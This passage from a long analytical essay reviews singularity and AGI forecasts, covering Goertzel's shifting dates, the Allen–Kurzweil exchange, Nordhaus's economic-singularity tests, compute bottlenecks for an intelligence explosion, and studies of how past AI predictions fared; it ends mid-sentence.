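LaTorra preferred to look at what machines could already design. He pointed to an article in *Scientific American* by John Koza, Martin Keane and Matthew Streeter, who used genetic programming on a supercomputer of 1,000 Pentium chips. The method starts with many candidate designs, keeps the better ones, mutates and recombines them, and repeats this for many generations. In electronics, it had duplicated 15 patented inventions, six of them patented after January 2000. The researchers were also seeking a patent on a new controller it had produced.

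This measures design work directly, so it is closer than any price to what Eder wanted to know. But a circuit is a favourable case, because someone has already decided what it should do and a computer can score every candidate without help. An engineer doing "general design tasks" often has to decide what the design should do first.

### Ten years, if we really, really try

Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, says Goertzel helped organise artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a research field in the 2000s and that the Singularity Institute sponsored some of his early work. AGI here means a machine that can apply what it learns in one context to another. In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity, If We Really, Really Try", which implies a date of 2016.

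Goertzel's forecast date shifted slightly. By August 2008 the talk had become IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), which points to 2017. At the Singularity Summit the next year, Goertzel said he had seven years left, which moved the date back to 2016. An unimpressed correspondent for The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he ended by asking for money and C++ programmers.

Computing trends played almost no part in Goertzel's forecast. Goertzel (2010) wrote in *what would it take to move rapidly* that he believed he had a recipe for a human-level thinking machine that would run on existing computers. The hardware term in the usual formula is then zero, so the forecast is only an estimate of the software lag.

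Goertzel planned to build an AI comparable to a young child. It would operate in a virtual world, where programmers don't have to deal with real cameras and motors and many researchers can work on it together. His company Novamente had started with exercises such as playing fetch and remembering that a hidden object still exists. By 2010 the aim was an "AGI toddler" that could respond sensibly to the request "Build me something surprising out of blocks." Researchers would then teach it, study it and develop it into more capable minds. Goertzel thought the step from toddler to prize-winning scientist might not take much longer, but he gave no figure for it.

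### Thirty-three people and $25 million

The 2006 title left "really, really try" undefined. Four years later Goertzel put a price on it:

- 10 AI programmers and 5 programmers for the underlying software
- 5 people for robots and 5 for the virtual world
- 5 support staff
- Goertzel himself, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager

At $130,000 each, these 33 people would cost $4.3 million a year. He rounded this up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office, which made $25 million over five years, or as little as $10 million outside the United States. He bet on having the toddler in five years, but allowed that it might take three, or seven to eight. Even if the money had come immediately, the toddler would have arrived around 2015, leaving about a year to get from there to a singularity.

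Goertzel's confidence came from his design, CogPrime, which he had been refining since about 1996. He argued that every part was very likely to work roughly as expected, and that if all of them did, the whole should reach human level. But if a design has ten parts, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all work is only 35 per cent. Goertzel acknowledged that several problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis, were still unsolved, and that he could be wrong.

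About 40 per cent of the design existed as software by then, depending on how it was measured. Goertzel warned that 40 per cent of a brain does not give 40 per cent of its abilities, especially since Novamente had mostly built the parts its commercial projects needed.

Goertzel did not get the money for his plan. In 2010 he expected enough to pay a handful of people for two years, plus help from graduate students at Xiamen University and small contributions from Novamente. He had spoken to a number of people rich enough to fund the plan, but their own experts tended to tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Even Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 did not help, because an investor who believed it "would probably start worrying about it around 2025". Goertzel concluded that he needed a demonstration striking enough to do for AGI what Sputnik had done for space flight, but he saw that he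 could hardly build one without the funding it was supposed to attract.

### The date after 2010

| When Goertzel spoke | What he expected | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | a positive singularity in ten years, with enough effort | 2016 |
| 2008 | the same in nine years | 2017 |
| 2009 | the same in seven years | 2016 |
| 2010 | a toddler in three to eight years, with $25 million | 2013 to 2018 |
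| 2020 | human-level AGI in five to seven years, with "reasonable funding" | 2025 to 2027 |
| 2024 | human-level AGI, most likely in 2029 or 2030 | 2027 at the earliest |

A 2011 timeline for OpenCog, the open-source project meant to implement the design, put full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021. In February 2019 Goertzel conceded that the project had attracted less money and progressed more slowly than he had hoped, but he still thought the basic architecture was sound.

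Goertzel made the same kind of promise a year later. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reports his estimate for a new version of OpenCog and a wider range of five to twenty years for the field as a whole. He also thought that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind were spending money on "intellectual dead ends". According to Futurism, he stressed at a summit in Panama that nobody had solid knowledge of when human-level AGI would arrive. In a more recent interview with Shapira, he put its arrival at 2029, with superintelligence following within months.

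Over twenty years, Goertzel's main date has therefore moved about thirteen years later. That is a large miss, but the date is getting closer, unlike the ones Finney complained about.

In January, Goertzel (2026) wrote in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* that human-level AI was "not there yet". He expected AI to contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems that year, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems. In November, as NDTV reported, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

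### Checking a price and checking a promise

Eder's forecast can be checked against actual prices and dates. His prices were right but the early part of his window was wrong, so the mistake lies in the brain estimate or the software.

Goertzel's promise was conditional on funding. Nobody gave him $25 million for the toddler in 2010, so its absence in 2015 doesn't show whether his plan would have worked. AI Impacts lists a similar forecast from 2007, in which Peter Voss expected human-level AI in less than ten years, and probably less than five, because other researchers were taking needlessly difficult routes. His forecast has no condition attached in that summary, and by 2017 it was wrong.

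Because Goertzel's ten-year forecast depended on funding, it also implied less about timing than it seemed to. Suppose a listener in 2006 had given his design an even chance of working on time if funded, and a one in ten chance of getting adequate funding. The chance of his project succeeding by 2016 would then have been 5 per cent. People who quoted "ten years" without the rest of the title presented a request for support as a prediction. Yudkowsky's target dates were easy to misread in the same way.

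One earlier trial came fairly close to meeting the condition. Between 1998 and 2001 Goertzel's company Webmind had an AGI research team of 45 people, more than the 33 he later asked for. If it kept all of them for three years, that was 135 person-years, compared with 165 in the 2010 plan. Webmind did not produce a toddler-level AGI. This is not a decisive test, because Goertzel said the work taught his group a good deal, including what not to do, and the later design was different. But it is still the best evidence of what such a team could do with funding, and it counts against the five-year estimate.

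Goertzel defended himself by comparison with Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s but never finished it. Babbage's ideas were right, but he lacked suitable components and funds. The comparison shows that a missed date can't refute a design. It is a much weaker defence of the date, since engineers first built general-purpose computers in the 1940s, about a century after Babbage's design. The date mattered little to Goertzel, who once said he would consider the work about as worthwhile if his time estimates were wrong by a factor of five.

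## Objections from software, complexity and economic growth

Goertzel thought his project mainly lacked money, but Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, thought the whole field lacked the necessary science. In October 2011 Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*, in response to Kurzweil's date of 2045. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming", according to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*. Other critics disputed the growth curves, and economists asked whether faster computers would speed up anything besides computing.

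### Allen and Greaves on software and the brain

Like Vinge in his later notes, Allen and Greaves doubted that software would keep up with hardware. Better hardware runs existing programs faster, but a singularity requires more capable programs. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get them: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that creating the software would require understanding human cognition first, and that researchers were "just scraping the surface" of it.

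They saw no reason for this understanding to arrive on an exponential schedule. They argued that science advances irregularly, and that the more closely researchers study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, a problem they called the complexity brake. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that the brain was getting harder to understand as scientists learned more, because closer study kept revealing more variation among neurons. They argued that even a complete map of the brain would not be enough to explain how it works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird, whose anatomy alone does not tell a programmer how the parts work together in flight.

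They also thought AI programs were brittle, since a program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in any other game. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had similarly complained in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* that software "breaks before it bends". He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from superintelligent robots.

Allen and Greaves did not estimate the strength of the complexity brake, that is, how much harder each advance in neuroscience is than the last. Their argument is therefore a reason to doubt the predicted date of 2045, but it cannot be used to calculate a later one.

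### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), quotes both sides at length. Allen and Greaves had objected that his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially, was not a physical law and could stop holding. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thought the same was true of a large number of unpredictable research projects.

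The comparison with a gas is weak. Physicists can derive a gas's behaviour because it contains an enormous number of molecules that move almost independently. Chip projects are far fewer and depend on one another's results, and no theory predicts how long their combined trend will last.

Kurzweil's answer on the brain was better. He argued that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If the genome's figure is 50 million bytes, each byte must account for two million connections, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. This is good evidence that the brain's initial design is compact. It is weaker evidence of how soon anyone will understand the brain, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to analyse. An adult brain also contains what it has learned. Kurzweil granted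 this but pointed out that AI systems can learn too.

He also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. He was looking for methods that biology might inspire, and he noted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. This brief remark matched what happened next more closely than anything else in the exchange.

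Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, defended the second route, duplication, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Progress on duplication has been slow, as Carlsmith's nematode worm example showed.

### What large neural networks did to the argument

The third route, creating something equivalent from scratch, was the productive one. In 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers then trained much larger networks on images, games and text. The basic methods were decades old, but computers had become about ten million times faster since the early experiments with such networks.

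A network of this kind borrows only a loose idea from biology, that of many simple units with adjustable connections. Its designers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the training sets the values of the connections. They do not need a theory of how people recognise a face or write a sentence, and they often can't explain how the finished network does it. Allen and Greaves's central premise, that capable software requires a detailed scientific understanding of cognition, was therefore wrong for a very wide range of abilities. The prediction in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* that imitating networks of neurons and then vastly enlarging them would be a "dead end trap" was also wrong. The complaint about brittleness is also much weaker now that a single language model can write software, translate and work on mathematics.

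Neural networks also weakened the separation between hardware and software on which the objection relied. If more computing power produces a better program through training, then software improves with hardware, though perhaps much more slowly. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that linear gains in performance required exponential growth in computing power. This is the same relationship as in Vinge's half-serious rule that the best possible software improves with the logarithm of the hardware.

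None of this vindicates Kurzweil's schedule, because he expected knowledge of the brain to supply the methods, and his hardware date left out the computing power needed for training. Allen and Greaves could still be right that there will be no singularity by 2045, although their main reason was wrong.

### If each improvement is harder than the last

A version of the complexity objection applies to machines that design other machines, whether or not anyone understands the brain. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A human team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. With twice the capacity for work, this AI can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40 per cent. The successor achieves a gain of only 19 per cent, and the series converges:

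**2^(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 2**

The AIs never become more than twice as intelligent as the first one. The essayist Gwern, who argues that complexity does not prevent AI, quotes a harsher version in which the first AI designs a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That result follows if a human team can design only an AI as intelligent as the team.

Naam's limit depends on giving each AI a single fixed period of work. If the machines keep working and build on what they have already done, the limit disappears. Let I be intelligence, measured by the design work a mind does in a year, and suppose that reaching level I takes total work proportional to I^p. Then:

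**rate of improvement ∝ I^(2 − p)**

With p = 2, Naam's case, intelligence keeps rising by the same amount each year. With p = 1 it grows exponentially, and with p below 1 it reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's shrinking intervals. So Naam was right that there is no takeoff if difficulty grows with the square, but wrong to conclude that progress would stop. He offered the square as an analogy, and nobody has measured p for intelligence.

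### S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who used growth curves to make business forecasts, argued that growth in nature and in markets follows an S-curve, usually the logistic curve, and that an exponential is only its early part. Finney had made much the same argument to the Extropians in 1997. Modis contributed a chapter to *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues.

A small example shows why past data cannot settle the matter. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every period, but has a ceiling K. On a logistic curve, its size after t periods is:

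**K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t))**

| Period | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,700 | 32,800 |
| 20 | 999 | 512,000 | 1,050,000 |

For the first five periods the three columns agree to within about 3 per cent, and real data on computer prices scatter by more than that. A forecaster in period 5 could fit an exponential very closely to any of them. By period 20 the columns differ by a factor of a thousand.

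The logistic curve falls below the exponential by roughly the share of the ceiling it has already reached. If measurements scatter by 10 per cent, the slowdown becomes visible only at about a tenth of the ceiling, when growth at the old pace would reach the ceiling in 3.3 more doublings. With a doubling time of eighteen months, that gives the forecaster about five years' warning.

By the same arithmetic, someone who fits a logistic curve to the early points cannot locate its ceiling, so Modis could not conclude from the data alone that growth will stop before a singularity. That conclusion needs a separate argument about what sets the limit, such as Moore's 1975 analysis of chip layouts.

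Kurzweil answered that S-curves come in series. On the website Edge, he described a "cascade" of them, each belonging to one technology. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes much smaller, he wrote in his reply to Allen, research pressure grew to find a replacement. The history of computing supports him, since transistors replaced tubes, integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, and graphics cards kept the cost of arithmetic falling after the speed of single processors had stalled. But a successor does not always appear in time. The top speed of human travel levelled off, and assemblers, which many forecasters expected to take over from silicon chips, have not appeared.

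Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing data points to fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil replied that adding more points made the trend clearer, and asked whether any calculating device of 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. None did, but this shows only that the curve goes up, which would also be true of a straight line or an S-curve.

### Carrying Moore's law into other fields

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, was less concerned with the limits of Moore's law than with its use in other fields. He pointed out in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that the law succeeded partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Forecasters applied its curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the study of the mind, which had no such plan.

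His best example is communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought alone, and in 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that this would be as fast as speech by 2020. But a twentyfold gain in four years means a doubling every eleven months, which would give about 180,000 letters a minute by 2020, some two hundred times faster than speech. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would give 640 letters, or roughly 130 short words, which is close to ordinary conversation, so the forecast fits Moore's law much better than it fits the measured progress.

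Nordmann's own objection was that the extrapolation ignored the real limit, the great concentration a person needed to send each bit. Removing that limit would take far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain. He found the same mistake in forecasts about the "lab on a chip", which gets many more measurements from a drop of blood. Doctors already had more data than they could use, so they needed advances in pathology and physiology before better chips could transform diagnosis.

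He thought such claims survived because specialists are sceptical about their own fields but have to take other people's on trust when they work on joint projects. This explanation fits the nanotechnology dates well, since Yudkowsky based his on the guesses of Drexler and other experts.

Nordmann also denied that technology in general was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and he thought the changes in his own lifetime were smaller. This argument is weaker because the result depends on which inventions one counts. One reader who set out to agree with him produced a very long list of changes since 1957. The same reader noted that a singularity does not require a history of acceleration, only enough processing power to produce an AI that can improve itself. That defence works for Good's argument but not for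 Kurzweil's, which relies on past acceleration.

### Nordhaus's model

Economists can test for a general acceleration without choosing which inventions to count. William Nordhaus of Yale did so in a 2015 working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He uses "singularity" for a point after which economic growth speeds up sharply, and sets the threshold at 20 per cent a year. Vinge used the word differently, but superhuman machines that transformed production ought to cause such an acceleration.

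Nordhaus noted that cheap computing need not affect growth much. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2012, while the economy grew at an ordinary pace. Computing cannot replace food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

The economic effect of cheaper computing depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which firms increase their use of computers relative to labour when computers become 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is above one, firms buy so much more computing that its share of their costs rises even as its price falls. If it is below one, that share shrinks, and other inputs limit production however cheap computing becomes.

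In the model, labour and capital produce a single output. All technical progress makes capital more effective, at a constant rate h, and people save a constant fraction of output to buy more capital. If α is capital's share of income and n is the growth rate of labour, then:

**growth of output = α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × n**

There are three cases:

- With an elasticity below one, α falls towards zero and output eventually grows only as fast as labour, however fast computers improve.
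- With an elasticity of exactly one, α stays constant and growth settles at n + αh ÷ (1 − α). If α is a third, h is 10 per cent and labour is constant, that is 5 per cent a year.
- With an elasticity above one, α rises towards one. The economy becomes information capital that produces more information capital, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

Nordhaus simulated the third case with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and capital that improved by 10 per cent a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Capital eventually took almost all income, but wages also rose, by 200 per cent a year in year 80, because workers had a tiny share of a huge total. *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in this simulation although the rate of innovation is constant. Unlike Yudkowsky's series, the simulated growth never becomes infinite at a particular date.

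### The seven tests

Nordhaus then asked whether the United States looked like the third case. One test concerns what consumers buy, and the other six concern production.

| What an approaching singularity predicts | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | Their share fell slightly, which took up to 0.1 points a year off growth | negative |
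| Productivity growth accelerates | It averaged 1.3 per cent a year from 1949 to 2014 and was slightly lower after 1990 | negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper faster and faster, relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5 per cent a year in the 1990s to 0.5 per cent in 2000–2012 | negative |
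| The capital stock grows rapidly relative to output | It shrank slowly relative to output in all three periods from 1960 to 2012 | negative |
| Information capital becomes a rising share of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8 per cent in 1960 to 6.4 per cent in 2012 | positive |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Growth slowed from 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 per cent in 2000–2013 | negative |

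Nordhaus used the two positive results to estimate a date for the singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income reaches 80 per cent. That share was around 40 per cent and rising by 0.47 points a year, so it would reach 80 per cent in about 85 years. He put the date at 2100, plus or minus 20 years, though his summary table lists 100 years, which would be about 2115. The estimate for information capital was later. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together made up 4.6 per cent of the capital stock in 1960 and 10.1 per cent in 2012, and at that pace they would reach 80 per cent around 2150.

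Nordhaus called the projection "clearly a primitive exercise", and it shares a fault with the forecasts it answers. It extends capital's share in a straight line, but the share does not rise that way in his own model, so the projected date will be wrong if the model is right. His tests also measure only how well past computers replaced past workers, and a machine able to do nearly any job would change the elasticity. A commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data. The commenter thought that economic arguments alone would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 per cent, but still saw a meaningful chance of an early one.

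Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, complained that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77 per cent of information technology, so any hidden benefit would show up as higher productivity in the industries that used it. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5 per cent of the economy. He calculated that if statisticians understated productivity growth there by 10 points a year, they would understate the total by 0.025 points, but the correct figure is 0.25. That is significant next to average productivity growth of 1.3 per cent, but he considered 10 points an upper bound, and even an error of that size could not hide explosive growth.

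In the published version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) revised the list and tested the elasticity directly. The estimates for labour and capital were so close to one that he could not tell whether they were above or below it. The model's most important number was therefore the one the data constrained least. He still concluded that the singularity was not near.

Davidson (2021) noted in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, but that the growth of world output has accelerated a great deal over 10,000 years. For most of that time, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and so still more output. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI could replace labour, investment could again produce more workers, in the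 form of machines. This is the third case Nordhaus described, but with a historical precedent, which makes a century of steady growth weaker evidence against a future break from that trend.

### The latest figures

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses five measures to follow three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds seven measures of its own. As of 1 July 2026, it rated two of the twelve measures as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. It rated growth in output, growth in labour productivity and growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) as neutral.

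The two strong results are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, much the same pair that passed in 2015. The lab compares each indicator with simulations that hold its trend flat after 2010, so an indicator can score well just by continuing its earlier rise, as both of these did. The mild results include real interest rates, electricity generation and the share of computers and similar equipment in business equipment. That equipment share had only recovered to its level of the early 2000s.

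Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, was more optimistic in February. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase". In this view, firms spend years reorganising around a new technology before they see much benefit.

Others interpret the same period differently. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares it with 2009, when output per hour rose because firms cut labour faster than output fell. In the late 1990s boom, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that the bank's measure of total factor productivity has grown only modestly, and that economists recognised the 1990s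 surge only when it was well under way.

Even the optimistic reading is far below 20 per cent growth. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that by 2040 rising wealth would make the debts of his time "seem like a molehill". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* asks whether this prediction feels true now that more than half of that period has passed.

### Would computing power limit AI research?

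An intelligence explosion in Good's sense could start with machines replacing labour in AI research alone, and there might be no visible effect on the rest of the economy until later. The dispute is then about two inputs to research, researchers' thinking and the computing power for their experiments. If AI makes thinking almost free while the stock of chips stays fixed, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power determines how much faster research can go.

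The table shows how many times faster research becomes under a standard production function with a constant elasticity, in which the two inputs have equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity | With 1,000 times as much thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 1.25 | 96 | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in research effort would only double the pace because of the bottleneck. At 0.9 there would still be a limit in principle, but it would be so high that it might not matter for years.

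In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first model counts all the computing power available for research and gives an elasticity well above one, so thinking could replace experiments. Their second model accounts for the fact that a full-scale experiment needs more computing power as the leading AI models grow. It gives an elasticity of about zero, in which case extra thinking would achieve almost nothing without more chips. Data from four companies over eleven years were too limited to show which model was right.

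Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimate about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. These estimates are judgements based on uncertain inputs, including how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which is the question Naam raises. Much also depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test each idea on a model of the largest size.

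## How past predictions have fared and how uncertain a curve-based date is

Davidson and Houlden attached probabilities to their estimates, which few singularity forecasters of the 1990s did. When a forecast gives only a year, readers can still check how similar forecasts turned out and calculate how far the year would move if the inputs were wrong.

### The 2012 database

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected them for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature, and 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

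The forecasters gave their dates in different forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year with a 50 per cent chance if the forecaster gave probabilities. If a forecaster dated only superintelligence, or only something short of human-level AI, he used that date unchanged. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, 24 years after the forecast, and Eder's 2015 to 2030 becomes 2022, 19 years after the forecast.

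The predictions often differed by fifty years or so, but many put AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). Armstrong and Kaj Sotala considered this weak evidence that people prefer such dates, perhaps because AI then seems close enough to matter but too far off to embarrass the forecaster. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

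They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a popular suspicion that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22 per cent) fell within five years of that date, which gives the suspicion little support.

None of this surprised Armstrong and Sotala, because psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala were particularly critical of arguments they called "Moore's law hence AI", and cited Bostrom and Eder as examples. These arguments assume that a predictable amount of hard work will produce AI. They hold up only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insights, and most forecasters did not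 try to show this.

Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. Unlike mathematicians, who at least knew what they had to prove, AI researchers did not know which insights they were missing.

### A misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had one for predictions based on "expert authority", roughly those relying on an expert's intuition instead of a model or an argument. That column marked exactly 62 predictions. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups because they gave reasons for some predictions but not others.

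Armstrong then compared the forecasters by field:

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Futurists | 47 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Others | 13 per cent | 50 per cent |
| All | 36 per cent | 22 per cent |

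The groups are small, but people who worked on general AI were about as optimistic as futurists, and outsiders were much more pessimistic. This doesn't show that the specialists knew more, since people who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it.

Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title. He argued that the case against expert forecasts still held because the experts contradicted one another, many past predictions had failed, and the research on expertise gave little reason to expect better forecasts. That seems fair, although disagreement proves only that most of the individual dates are wrong, and their average could still be informative.

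AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* analyses 65 predictions, after removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and adding some missing predictions. It found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI. If people expected AI at the end of their own lives, older forecasters would have predicted much shorter waits. It also found that people who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Nearly all the singularity dates from the Extropians and SL4 lists were volunteered in this way.

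The comparison with failed predictions was also weaker than it looked. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that comparing failed predictions with all predictions differs from comparing old ones with new ones. The cleaned data still show that forecasters before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for human-level machines. The six predictions made before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but the 63 computer scientists surveyed in 1973 were less so, and almost all of them expected such machines to take more than twenty years.

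Finney's impression in 1997 was that the predicted wait for a singularity stayed the same, so the predicted date got a year later every year. This contradicts Yudkowsky's "meta" forecast of 2008, which assumed that the date was getting closer.

The sample is also less varied than one might expect from 95 entries. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2016, found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He suspected that Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations had influenced many later experts, which may partly explain why expert forecasts agree with hardware curves when they do. Muehlhauser found such curves "of very limited usefulness" and gave a 70 per cent chance that human-level AI would take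 between 10 and 120 years.

Some evidence favours extrapolation. Muehlhauser cites a large review of past technology forecasts, which found that those based on quantitative trends usually did better than expert judgement. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also preferred models to judgement. They asked volunteers to check the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and the predictions did surprisingly well, though Kurzweil's own assessment of his record was very inaccurate. But a trend can be a good guide to the quantity it measures without showing when AI will arrive.

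### How errors in the inputs spread

The table shows how much a date from the usual formula depends on its inputs. It starts from computers that performed 10^12 operations a second, as Yudkowsky's message of November 1996 did, and varies the other two inputs over the range that forecasters of the period used.

| Brain estimate (operations a second) | Doublings needed | Date at 18 months per doubling | Date at 24 months per doubling |
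|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.3 | 2001 | 2003 |
| 10^14 | 6.6 | 2006 | 2009 |
| 10^15 | 10.0 | 2011 | 2016 |
| 10^16 | 13.3 | 2016 | 2023 |
| 10^17 | 16.6 | 2021 | 2029 |

The dates run from 2001 to 2029, without any allowance for software. Yudkowsky gave only one year from this table, 2021, so readers of his message could not have known that equally reasonable inputs would have moved it twenty years earlier or eight years later. The range would be wider if the price of the computer also varied, since a $1,000 computer reaches a given speed about twenty years after a $10 million one.

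The two inputs do not matter equally. A tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, or five to seven years. An extra six months per doubling adds less than two years to the first row and more than eight to the last. If the errors are independent, their combined effect is roughly:

**(error in date)² = (3.32 × T × error in brain estimate)² + (n × error in T)²**

T is the doubling time in years, n is the number of doublings, and the error in the brain estimate is in powers of ten. The calculation assumes a central brain estimate of 10^15, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and a doubling time of 1.75 years, with a standard deviation of an eighth of a year. The ranges in the table then cover about 95 per cent of the probability. The central date is 2013. The brain estimate contributes an error of 5.8 years and the doubling time only 1.2, which combine to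 5.9 years, so the 95 per cent range for the hardware is about 2001 to 2025. A forecaster in the 1990s could not have narrowed this range much by refining the doubling time.

Uncertainty about how long software will lag behind hardware widens the range further. If the lag is equally likely to be anything from zero to twenty years, the central date moves to 2023 and the range becomes about 2007 to 2040. The twenty-year limit is a guess, and the hardware data could not have improved it.

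The speed of the leading supercomputers doubled about every sixteen months between 2005 and 2018, slightly faster than in the table. The curve reliably predicted computing power, but it had to cover a wide range of possible requirements because nobody knew how much computing power AI would need.

### Multiplying the steps

Even a correct hardware date is only one of several things that have to go right. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divides Vinge's argument into three steps, each of which requires the one before:

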